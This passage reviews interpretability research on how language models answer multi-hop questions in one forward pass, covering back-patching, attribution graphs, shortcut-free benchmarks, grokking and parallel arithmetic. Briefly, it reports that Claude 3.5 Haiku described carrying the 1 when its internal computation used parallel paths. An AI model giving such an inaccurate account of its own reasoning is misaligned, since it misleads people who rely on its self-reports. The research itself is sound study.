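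| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, end of first phrase | Bridge entity, last position | Answer, last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 15.3 / 16.4 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 18.2 / 17.9 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 14.3 / 15.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 35.2 / 34.5 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.4 / 9.2 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
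| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 12.2 / 12.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

On correctly answered questions, the bridge entity became readable at the end of the first phrase in roughly the lowest third of the layers. The answer became readable at the last position several layers later, near the middle of the stack. This order fits the three-stage account, but these depths are averages over only the questions where the reading worked. It worked on 46–75% of correctly answered questions for the bridge entity and 71–86% for the answer.

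Biran and colleagues checked whether information moves between the two positions by stopping the last position from attending to the end of the first phrase in seven neighbouring layers at a time. This test or one of two lens-like readings detected a transfer in 71–97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

The table fits less well with the idea that the model looks up the answer from a copy of the bridge entity at the last position. In three of the six models, the answer became readable there before the bridge entity did, even on correctly answered questions. The model might instead do the second lookup where the first phrase ends. In the "Superstition" prompt, the words "mother" and "singer" both come before the song title, so the information for both hops is available by the end of the title.

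### What "too late" would mean

Biran and colleagues propose that models fail when they finish the first hop at layers above those that hold the second fact. For this to be true, the bridge entity must appear later in failures than in successes, and the higher layers must be unable to look up the second fact.

The evidence for the first part is mixed. The bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes by three layers in Llama 3 8B, two in Llama 3 70B and about one in Pythia 12B. The difference was negligible in Llama 2 7B, and in the other two models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures.

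Biran and colleagues also found that, in five of the six models, information moved to the last position earlier in failures than in successes. In Llama 3 8B's failures, it moved at about layer 7 on average, well before the bridge entity became readable at layer 12. In its successes, the bridge entity became readable at about layer 9 and information moved at about layer 10. So information may sometimes move to the last position before the first hop has finished. But the attention test counted any change in the model's text for failures, while for successes it counted only the loss of the correct answer. The looser criterion for failures can make the transfer appear to happen earlier.

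The second part assumes that models store facts mainly in lower layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for minimal sets of layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall a single fact. These sets often skipped layers, and a fact could have more than one set, such as a compact set of early layers and a more spread-out set that extended into higher layers. So if the model identifies the bridge entity too late to use the early layers, it might still recall the second fact using later ones.

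### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues tested their explanation with back-patching. They ran a question the model had got wrong and saved the residual stream at one position in a higher layer. They then reran the question, replaced the stream at the same position in a lower layer with the saved vector, and let the model continue. If the bridge entity had formed too late in the first run, the patch would make it available early enough for the lower layers to use.

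The table shows how often back-patching led to the right answer, along with the number of possible pairs of a higher and a lower layer:

| Model | Possible pairs | End of first phrase | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

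These rates are much less impressive than they look, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers produced the right answer. If each of 496 pairs independently had a 0.1% chance of producing it by accident, at least one would succeed on 39% of questions. Neighbouring pairs give similar results, so the rate from chance alone could be much lower, but Biran and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors or vectors from other questions.

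The models may also have been close to giving the right answer already. Patchscopes could decode it from the last position in 33–65% of the failures, so almost any disturbance that weakened the wrong answer might have been enough to correct the output. On questions the models had already answered correctly, back-patching kept the right answer 100% of the time, but this figure means little because only one layer pair per question had to preserve it.

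The layer pairs that worked best depended on the token position. At the last position in Llama 2 13B, back-patching worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but at the end of the first phrase it worked best when the saved vector came from a low layer. Biran and colleagues suggest that this gives the model a better chance of completing the first hop. If so, some of the successes come from repairing the first hop, not from moving a late bridge entity to the layers that hold the second fact.

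Even a well-controlled success would show only that extra processing helps, because the vector passes through many layers again and any of them might improve the answer for reasons unrelated to where the second fact is stored. A better test would be to choose one pair of layers using half of the questions and measure the success rate on the other half.

### When the first hop starts from a picture

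Vision-language models offer a more direct test, because some of them recognise an image in much later layers than they would recognise a name. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared 14 such models with the language models they were built on. Each model had to identify the subject of a picture, such as a glacier (the first hop), and then recall a fact about it to answer a question, such as which country it is in (the second hop).

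Eleven of the 14 models recalled fewer facts from pictures than their language models did from names, even though the comparison included only pictures they had identified correctly. LLaVA-MORE-8B, for example, answered 23% of questions correctly, compared with 41% for its language model. In this model and two similar ones, probes could not identify what a picture showed until the middle or later layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy, probes could do so from the start. This fits the hypothesis that the first hop comes too late, but Gemma and Qwen also had much more training on images.

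Venhoff and colleagues then took questions that the three late-recognising models got wrong and their language models got right. They copied the outputs of the language model's early MLPs at the subject's name into the vision-language model. This recovered 35% of the answers on average. Putting the same outputs at random positions recovered 16%, and back-patching with one fixed choice of layers recovered 13%.

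The last figure suggests how much of the back-patching success depends on trying many pairs of layers, although pictures and text may differ in other ways. The 35% is also somewhat inflated, because Venhoff and colleagues chose the position where the copied outputs would most favour the language model's answer. Still, it is good evidence that these models lacked something early MLPs normally provide when the model reads a name.

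### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers a two-hop question. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

They replaced the model's MLPs with a network of 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as Texas. From this they built an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activate which others on a given prompt. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while in parallel the word "capital" activates features that lead the model to name a capital. Together, the two groups make "Austin" more likely. A direct link from Dallas to Austin also operates alongside this two-step route, bypassing Texas.

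The graph describes the replacement network, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

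If the shortcut alone had determined the answer, replacing Texas would not have changed "Austin". But the swap doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers could choose how strongly to activate the new features. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are successes.

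Later studies extended the example to more places. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) found features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Strengthening these features made the right answer more likely, even on questions that the model answered incorrectly. In Gemma 2, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) changed features to redirect the answer to the intended capital, which worked for 72.8% of pairs of states. Some of the changed features were for the city or the answer, so the figure doesn't measure the role of the state alone.

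#### Which copy of Texas matters

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) ran the clearest test of where a model uses the bridge entity. They asked Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, about the capitals of US states and of countries, and kept only the 25 US and 30 world questions it answered correctly.

The Jacobian lens could read the state at the city's position from about layer 7, whereas the logit lens couldn't until layer 22. The Jacobian lens uses the average effect of changes at a given layer on the model's output, so it can also detect information that only later positions will use. At the last position, the state became readable at about layer 23 and the capital at about layer 27.

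Zahedi and colleagues then replaced only the part of the stream that represented the state. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" in layer 21 made the model answer "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for 92% of US pairs, while random changes of the same size never worked. Swapping the state at the last position produced the new capital for at most 8% of US pairs, and in the Dallas example it made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". So the model seems to find the capital using the copy of the state at the city's position, although the copy at the last position is just as readable.

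The swap also shows that the upper third of this Gemma model can still retrieve a second fact, at least for well-known capitals. The stream at layer 21 held nothing specific to California until the researchers added it, so the model must have retrieved Sacramento in the 13 layers above. Less familiar facts may be different, and the experiment doesn't explain failures because it left out the questions that Gemma got wrong.

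### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu and colleagues argue that the three-stage account doesn't extend to longer chains. They used Patchscopes on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops to find the first layer where the first bridge entity became readable at the position of the question's subject, and the first layer where the final answer became readable at the last position. If the model resolved the hops in order, the bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the answer.

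For two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable before the answer on average, at layer 4.6 compared with 10.1. For four-hop questions, the order reversed, with the bridge entity at layer 5.6 and the answer at 4.2. Among questions where both were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop cases. The order was therefore reversed in many two-hop questions, even though the bridge entity came first on average.

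To explain this, Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many possible answers at once, using the wording of the whole question as well as any bridge entity. Attention in the higher layers then selects among them. They treat the model's prediction as a mixture of routes, which for the running example is roughly:

P(Lula) ≈ P(chain) × P(Stevie Wonder | "Superstition", singer) × P(Lula | Stevie Wonder, mother) + P(direct) × P(Lula | direct) + other routes

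Here P(chain) and P(direct) are the weights of the two main routes. Each extra hop adds a factor to the chain. If every hop succeeds 90% of the time, a two-hop chain succeeds 81% of the time and a four-hop chain only 66%, so the direct route can become more important in longer questions. But nobody has measured the weights independently, and if they can be chosen freely, the formula could fit almost any result.

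On this account, back-patching works because a vector from a higher layer already contains information about likely answers, and moving it down strengthens the early recall of the right one. The model wouldn't need extra layers for a second lookup. Both accounts predict that back-patching will sometimes succeed, so its success can't show which is correct.

#### How strong the evidence for inversion is

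The order in which entities become readable depends heavily on the reading method. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce random text from low layers, including common country and city names that match the target entity by chance. A single chance match can make an entity appear many layers too early. After they filtered out continuations that had little to do with the question, the four-hop averages were still inverted, but by less than one layer. They report no estimate of how often chance alone would reverse the order.

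Their causal test only partly supports this explanation. They added noise to the question's subject, saved the resulting activations, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run to measure how far the right answer's probability fell. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, changing low layers near the end of the question had more effect than changing the subject's position, especially for longer chains. The same change had much less effect in Llama 3 8B. Yet on average, the final answer never came before the first bridge entity in GPT-J, while in Llama 3 it did for four-hop questions. Llama 3 therefore showed the inversion more clearly but relied less on the early signal that was supposed to explain it.

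The Gemma results give a more direct reason not to infer how a model reached an answer from the order in which entities become readable. On the questions about countries, when Zahedi and colleagues replaced the country at the city's position, the model gave the new country's capital for 98% of pairs. Yet at the last position, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, which on its own would suggest a memorised link from city to capital. An answer can therefore be readable before or alongside the bridge entity at one position and still depend on the bridge entity at another.

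### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Changing the bridge entity during back-patching would help distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a model knows that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and that his mother is Lula, but gets the combined question wrong. Researchers could save the stream at the end of the first phrase from a higher layer, replace Stevie Wonder in it with Michael Jackson, and insert the result at a lower layer. If back-patching gives the model another chance to do the second lookup, the model should name Michael Jackson's mother, Katherine. If back-patching only strengthens an answer the model has already recalled, the model should still say "Lula".

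The researchers should choose the layers on one set of questions, test them on another, and compare the results with random changes of the same size. They would also need to check that the replacement worked. In Gemma, swaps based on the Jacobian lens almost never changed the answer in a task about opposites, although copying the whole stream from another prompt succeeded 80% of the time. An unchanged answer is evidence against the second lookup only if the same edit can change the answer on questions the model gets right.

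Showing that the second lookup happens would not prove that the first hop came too late. To test the timing, researchers could take the stream at "Stevie Wonder" from the direct question about his mother and insert it into the two-hop question at successively higher layers. The highest layer at which the model still answers "Lula" would be the latest point at which the first hop could finish in time. If the too-late hypothesis is right, the bridge entity should usually form before this layer when the model succeeds and after it when the model fails.

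## Right answers reached without a long chain

A model can answer a four-hop question correctly without taking four dependent steps. It may use a memorised link, guess, or solve the problem properly with a mostly parallel method. The difference shows on new problems, where a memorised link doesn't help but a parallel algorithm still gives the right answer.

### Removing the memorised links

Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and the United States hosted that year's Games. But Johansson is American, so her name often appears near "United States", which is also a likely ending for any sentence about a country. Either association gives the right answer without the model having to work out the year.

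In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called SOCRATES to exclude questions that models could answer through shortcuts. They started with about 100,000 two-hop questions and searched six public training corpora, totaling about 4.8 billion documents. They dropped a question if any document contained both the first item and the answer, under any of their names. They also dropped questions where a small model could guess the country from a name alone. This check removed the University of Washington, whose name suggests its country, but not Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel. After they removed some questions of the most common type, 7,232 remained.

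Further checks depended on the model. A question didn't count if the model also answered it correctly when the prompt said "the person" instead of the name. Answers in which the model wrote out the bridge entity first didn't count either. A model's latent composability is the share it answered correctly of the remaining questions for which it knew both facts.

The best of the 41 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored only 8.4% and 7.6% overall without a chain of thought. They scored 82.6% and 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country, but 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o reached 92.8% overall, and the type of bridge entity mattered much less.

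Scores were about three times as high on a comparison set with nearly the same mix of relations but no filters. For 85% of the questions in an older benchmark about celebrities, the first item and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single training corpus.

Both kinds of question need two lookups, so the number of lookups can't explain the gap between country and year questions. Yang and colleagues speculate that training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined. They also used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B and could read the bridge entity more often when it was a country. The model may therefore fail on many of the year questions before the second lookup begins.

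Only 166 of the 7,232 questions have a country as the bridge, and fewer count for any one model, so the country result is based on a small sample. Missed co-occurrences are probably not the main explanation, because a further filter based on Google Search lowered the scores by only about 3% in relative terms. Looser associations could still help. For example, a model might associate the Royal University of Law and Economics with Cambodian topics in general, including the national anthem, without looking up the country as a separate step.

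Yang and colleagues could run a stricter check on OLMo 7B because its training data is public. They confirmed that the first item and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. Of 110 questions for which the model learned both facts, it answered 13 correctly at some point in training. In 12 of those cases, it had learned both facts before answering correctly. Two-hop recall can emerge from ordinary training, but it was rare in this small model.

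Familiar names also help when the prompt states every fact. In *ImplicitHop*, three large open models correctly answered 4–29% of six-hop questions when the facts used invented names and 36–71% when they used real ones. The models correctly answered only 2–6% from memory alone. Stored knowledge evidently helps them with some of the links, so a test with real names overstates how many stated links they can follow.

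### Two routes in the same model

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used the logit lens to look for intermediate results when a small Llama 3 model answered questions correctly. The English antonym appeared before the Spanish word when the model gave the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, but no director appeared before the year when it gave the birth year of a film's director. Across all tasks, 82% of examples showed either a clear intermediate result or almost no trace of one.

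The direct route was more common on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding came close to the vector for the answer. On these tasks, the model may treat "film to director's birth year" as a single relation. How close this approximation came accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks in how visible the intermediate result was. Accuracy was only weakly related to the route, so a high score doesn't indicate which route a model used.

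The logit lens can miss an intermediate result, so failing to find the director is weaker evidence than finding the antonym. But Khandelwal and Pavlick found similar patterns with Patchscopes, and their interventions on the intermediate results also supported the distinction.

### Arithmetic that works only in a familiar pattern

Models can rely less on memorised links when doing arithmetic with arbitrary variables. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on problems of one to five steps, such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, what is c?". The model had to answer immediately.

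When every problem listed its equations in the order of calculation, the model learned to solve them step by step. It correctly answered all new problems of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems. Causal patching showed that the first number's effect moved to later equations at higher layers. When Lin and colleagues changed the early numbers but kept an intermediate result the same, the effect faded once the model had computed that result. A trained transformer can therefore carry out a sequence of reasoning steps across its layers.

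A second model, trained on equations in shuffled order, got only about 40% of five-step problems right, even when the test listed the equations in order. Most of its errors came on problems with an equation that subtracts a variable, such as b = 10 − a. The table shows its accuracy on problems in forward order:

| Steps | No variable subtracted | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% |
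| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that this model adds and subtracts the numbers in order without computing the variables' values. In the example above, this gives the right answer, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the middle equation is b = 10 − a, the right answer is 6, but the same method gives 6 + 2 − 10 + 4 = 2. About a third of random five-step problems subtract no variable, and by the figures in the table, those problems supply roughly three-quarters of the model's right answers.

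Adding all the numbers together can give the right answer if each has the correct sign. With b = 10 − a, for example, c equals 4 + 10 − 6 − 2. A number's sign flips each time a later equation subtracts the variable that contains it. Once a model knew the order of the equations, it could count the flips for every number in parallel and then add the signed numbers, which would be an exact algorithm with little serial depth. The trained model seems to have learned to add the numbers but not to count the sign flips.

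Large models showed the same weakness. Lin and colleagues gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with about 70 billion parameters, and asked for the answer alone. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% when no variable was subtracted to about 30% when two were. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. The small model that worked step by step lost little accuracy as equations that subtract a variable became more common, which suggests that the cause is not just that subtracting a variable is a harder operation.

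### Merging moves in a tree

Other trained models have learned a parallel method that gives exact answers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* Most of their analysis used a 12-layer Pythia model, which has too few layers to follow 100 rearrangements one at a time. It also can't have memorised the answers, because even three objects allow more than 10^77 sequences.

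Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and four moves swap places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Applying the moves one at a time gives BAC, BCA, ACB and finally CAB. A model can instead merge neighbouring moves, the method theorists used to prove that shallow solutions exist. In the first round, it merges moves 1 and 2, which together send the first object to the end, and moves 3 and 4, which do the same. In the second round, it merges the two results into a rearrangement that sends the first two objects to the end, which turns ABC into CAB. With this method, 100 moves take seven rounds.

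Some of the models appeared to use only this method. Others first used parity, whether the number of swaps is odd or even. An even number of swaps can turn ABC only into ABC, BCA or CAB, and an odd number only into ACB, BAC or CBA. Four is even, so a model can rule out half of the six orders without checking which places were swapped. Counting swaps takes only a few layers, however long the sequence. The model then merges moves as before to find the right order among the remaining three.

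Li and colleagues distinguished these methods by how quickly information spread with depth. In a step-by-step method, each layer would extend the tracked sequence by about one move. In the trained models, probes could read the final order for sequences whose length grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. They also changed the first move and restored the original activations over the opening part of the sequence, and the part they had to restore grew exponentially with depth too. In the models that used parity, probes could read the parity in early layers, where some attention heads attended almost exclusively to moves that change it.

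The two methods would produce these patterns, but Li and colleagues caution that the patterns don't prove the models use exactly those methods. The models were also trained for a long time on this one task, and the study doesn't establish whether language models track ordinary events in the same way.

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. A sudden failure on longer sequences therefore doesn't prove that a model had only memorised associations. The models that merged moves without using parity generally handled longer sequences. Sometimes the method a model learned depended only on the order of the training data, so the architecture and the task don't determine how a model will use its layers.

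#### A parallel rule that ignores order

Models trained on general text seem to track changes with a cruder parallel rule. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested CodeLlama-13B and Llama 3.1 70B on short texts about objects in boxes. Each text listed every box's contents, then some changes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and then asked what one box contained.

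At the last token, probes on CodeLlama could read the contents of that box with nearly 90% accuracy. If the model applied the changes in order, the box's earlier contents should have been readable at lower layers, but they weren't. Tang and colleagues conclude that models gather the relevant objects in parallel, only after the question appears.

When an object is removed from a box, the models mark it as removed and make it a less likely answer. The mark applies to the object in every box, which worked on the original test because each object appeared in only one. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote texts on which this rule should fail. In one, the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 49%. When an object was removed and later put into another box, CodeLlama-13B failed in 62% of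 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 1%.

The rule works for new objects and boxes, so it is more than a memorised association. It fails when the order or location of a removal matters, although one of these failures had mostly disappeared in the larger model.

### Two paths to a sum

*Circuit Tracing* examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, using the same kind of attribution graph as the Dallas example. For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths that run in parallel. One combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Later features combine these results to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model answers correctly as long as the estimate is off by less than five.

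The method taught in school is more serial, because the tens digit depends on the carry from the units. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how many dependent steps it took.

The model has memorised the sums of pairs of final digits, but not the answers to whole problems. There are only 100 such pairs, compared with 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. Anthropic's researchers also found the features for 6 + 9 active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, these features helped the model predict the year, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced them with features for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

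A parallel calculation can also be one step in a longer chain. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model takes three dependent steps, converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. In the second step, groups of neurons in layer 18 separately compute the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers. Remainders of 0, 4 and 4 fit 14, but they also fit 4 and 24, so the model also needs a rougher measure of the sum's size. When Goodfire changed this layer's output, the predicted month changed too. However, Goodfire had to make the signals many times stronger than normal, so the account is incomplete.

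Some parallel methods of addition are only approximate. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that language models use a rule that predicts each carry by looking only one digit ahead. In 346 + 157, a model that writes the hundreds digit first has to choose between 4 and 5. The tens add up to 9, so the choice depends on the units, which the rule ignores. With two random numbers, the tens add up to exactly 9 only one time in ten. With four numbers, the units can carry as much as 3, and the carry from the tens is uncertain about three times in ten. This fits the finding that the rule works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more.

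### Telling the methods apart

Memorised links, step-by-step chains and tree merging predict different results when researchers change the problem:

| Method | New combination of known facts or moves | Replacing an intermediate result | Twice as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised link | Fails | Answer stays the same | No extra layers |
| Step-by-step chain | Works | Answer changes to match | About twice as many layers |
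| Merging in a tree | Works | Answer changes to match | One more round |

The simplest test is to give the model new combinations of parts it can handle separately. Invented names are enough when the facts are stated in the prompt, but researchers have to control the training text when the facts are in the weights. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) did this with fictional people in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* and found that two-hop skill never extended to people who were missing from the two-hop training examples.

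Researchers can also change a fact in the middle of the chain. If they edit a model so that it names a different singer for "Superstition", but it still gives Lula as the singer's mother, the model may be using a direct link from the song to Lula. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes "shortcut neurons" that store such links and often cause these edits to fail. An unchanged answer isn't conclusive, though, because the edit may have altered only the layers the model uses when asked directly who the singer is.

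Rules that are only partly right can pass both of these tests. The model that chained numbers solved many problems it had never seen, and its errors became clear only when Lin and colleagues sorted the problems by how many variables were subtracted in each. Researchers need to work out what answers a suspected rule would give and test the model on problems where those answers are wrong. A random test set may contain few such problems, and average accuracy then hides the failure.

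Researchers have to look at the intermediate results to tell a tree from a step-by-step chain. In the example with three objects, a chain computes the order after three moves, ACB, while a tree computes the combined effect of moves 3 and 4, which a chain never needs. Researchers could take that combined effect from a run with different moves and insert it into the original run. If the final order changes to match, the model has merged the moves. The test works best when the model has to output only the final order, because a model that outputs the order after every move will compute ACB whichever method it uses.

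## What training can teach a model to do in one forward pass

A model can fail to follow a chain of steps in one forward pass for three reasons. There may be no weights that let a model of its size do it. Suitable weights may exist, but training may not produce them. Or training may produce a method that works on short chains but fails on longer ones. Tests on commercial models rarely separate these causes, because outsiders don't know which chains appeared in the training text. Researchers therefore train models on invented facts or artificial puzzles, so that they control what the models learn from.

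Training can leave a transformer able to do much less than its weights could allow. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with L ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(L−3) links ahead when it searches a graph, so eight layers could look 33 links ahead. In *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026), an eight-layer model trained on a simpler search task learned to find targets only three links away.

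### Composition that appears long after memorisation

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. Each of 2,000 entities had 20 relations to other entities, which made 40,000 single facts. The training set contained all of these, along with many two-hop facts of the kind "Barack's wife was born in 1964". Wang and colleagues never used 5% of the single facts in the two-hop training examples. They could then test the model both on new combinations of facts that it had seen in other two-hop examples and on combinations of facts that it had only seen alone.

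The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 weight updates, but at that point it got at most 9% of new combinations right. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and its accuracy slowly rose to almost 100% on new combinations of facts it had already seen in other combinations. This took around 50 times as many updates as fitting the training data. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. The model never learned to combine facts it had only seen alone, even after two million updates.

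Causal patching and the logit lens suggested that, early in training, the model mostly linked the first entity and the two relations directly to the answer. After grokking, the lower five layers appeared to find the bridge entity, and the upper three appeared to use it to look up the second fact.

Wang and colleagues explain the switch by how much each method has to store. In their main run, the training set had roughly 274,000 two-hop facts built from 38,000 single-hop facts, a ratio of about seven to one. Memorising everything takes about 312,000 entries, while the two-step method needs at most two copies of each single-hop fact, or 76,000 entries. Weight decay favours the more compact method, and stronger weight decay made grokking faster. A higher ratio of two-hop to single-hop facts also made it faster, while adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference. With 18 two-hop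 facts per single-hop fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

The same account explains why the model failed on facts that appeared in training only on their own. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact used as a second hop, but storing that copy doesn't lower the training loss if the fact is never used that way. The fact is therefore stored only in the lower layers, which the computation has already passed by the time it completes the first hop. When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share weights with the first four, the model began to combine these facts, though it learned to do so much more slowly than with facts it had been trained to combine.

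An ordinary transformer did not have this problem with comparisons, such as which of two people is older. It looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the higher layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. It could therefore use facts that had appeared only on their own in training as well as any others.

However, long training doesn't guarantee a two-step method. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that share weights between layers and found that grokking and the two-step circuit can each occur without the other.

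### More hops need more examples and more layers

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended this kind of experiment to four hops. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on 500 invented people connected by 20 relations, with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". The training set included all the individual facts and a random sample of the questions. The table shows the smallest sample they tried that gave at least 80% accuracy on new questions. The last column shows how many layers gave more than 90% accuracy on a smaller version of the task, for which they trained models with two to five layers.

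| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 3 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 4 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 5 |

Each extra hop required about ten times as many training questions. The increase from two hops to three may be larger, because Yao and colleagues didn't try fewer than 20,000 two-hop questions. The thresholds were sharp. On three-hop questions, accuracy rose from 5% with 100,000 training questions to 95% with 200,000. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 didn't reduce the number of questions needed, and neither did using larger models, up to 770 million parameters, on the smaller task.

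Yao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of possible combinations of relations, rather than the number of facts in each chain. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the amount of data it had needed for two-hop questions. But this restriction may also have shortened the chain, because each of the 100 people who could start a question then had only one possible person two hops away. The model could have memorised those 100 pairs and treated the first two hops as one.

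The trained four-hop model looked up the people in order. Yao and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position with one from a question that differed in a single intermediate person. Changing the first person had the most effect in layer 1, changing the second mainly had an effect in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people had an effect in higher layers. This fits the expectation that facts stored in the weights need about one round of lookup per hop.

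Yao and colleagues also proved that depth must grow with the number of hops k in the worst case:

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

Here p is the number of bits per value, d is the width of the residual stream and H is the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question. The bound is also far too weak to explain the results in the table. For a model with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit values, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem wouldn't require a second layer until a question had more than a million hops. The evidence for one extra layer per hop comes from the experiment, which covers only three chain lengths.

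When Yao and colleagues trained the model on two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, it needed 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 easier ones, instead of two million four-hop questions. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start helped only a little. Without this curriculum, the lookups for the first three people all appeared in the model at about the same time, after around 17,000 of the 40,000 weight updates. With it, the early stages built the first lookups in the lower layers and the later stages added to them. Even with the curriculum, four-hop questions needed more data than three-hop ones.

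### Teaching new facts to existing models

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether pretrained models could combine new facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on invented couples and birthplaces. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such chains, the training data also included a two-hop question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For another 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings.

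On those 243 chains, the models could recall the individual facts and usually answered the two-hop question if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two open models even assigned the right answer about the same probability as an answer taken at random from another question.

The models' ability to answer two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps depended on how they were given the facts. Llama 3 8B answered some of these questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt stated them. The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the model could have learned a direct link between the subject of the question and the answer.

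The strongest evidence that models can combine separately learned facts comes from questions that link an invented fact to a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B which real things fictional people liked best, such as a programming language, and then asked who created that thing or when it was released. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly without writing out any reasoning first. When asked directly for the real fact, such as who created the language, it was right only about 65% of the time. No training document could have linked a fictional person to the creator of that person's favourite language, so the model must have connected them through the language.

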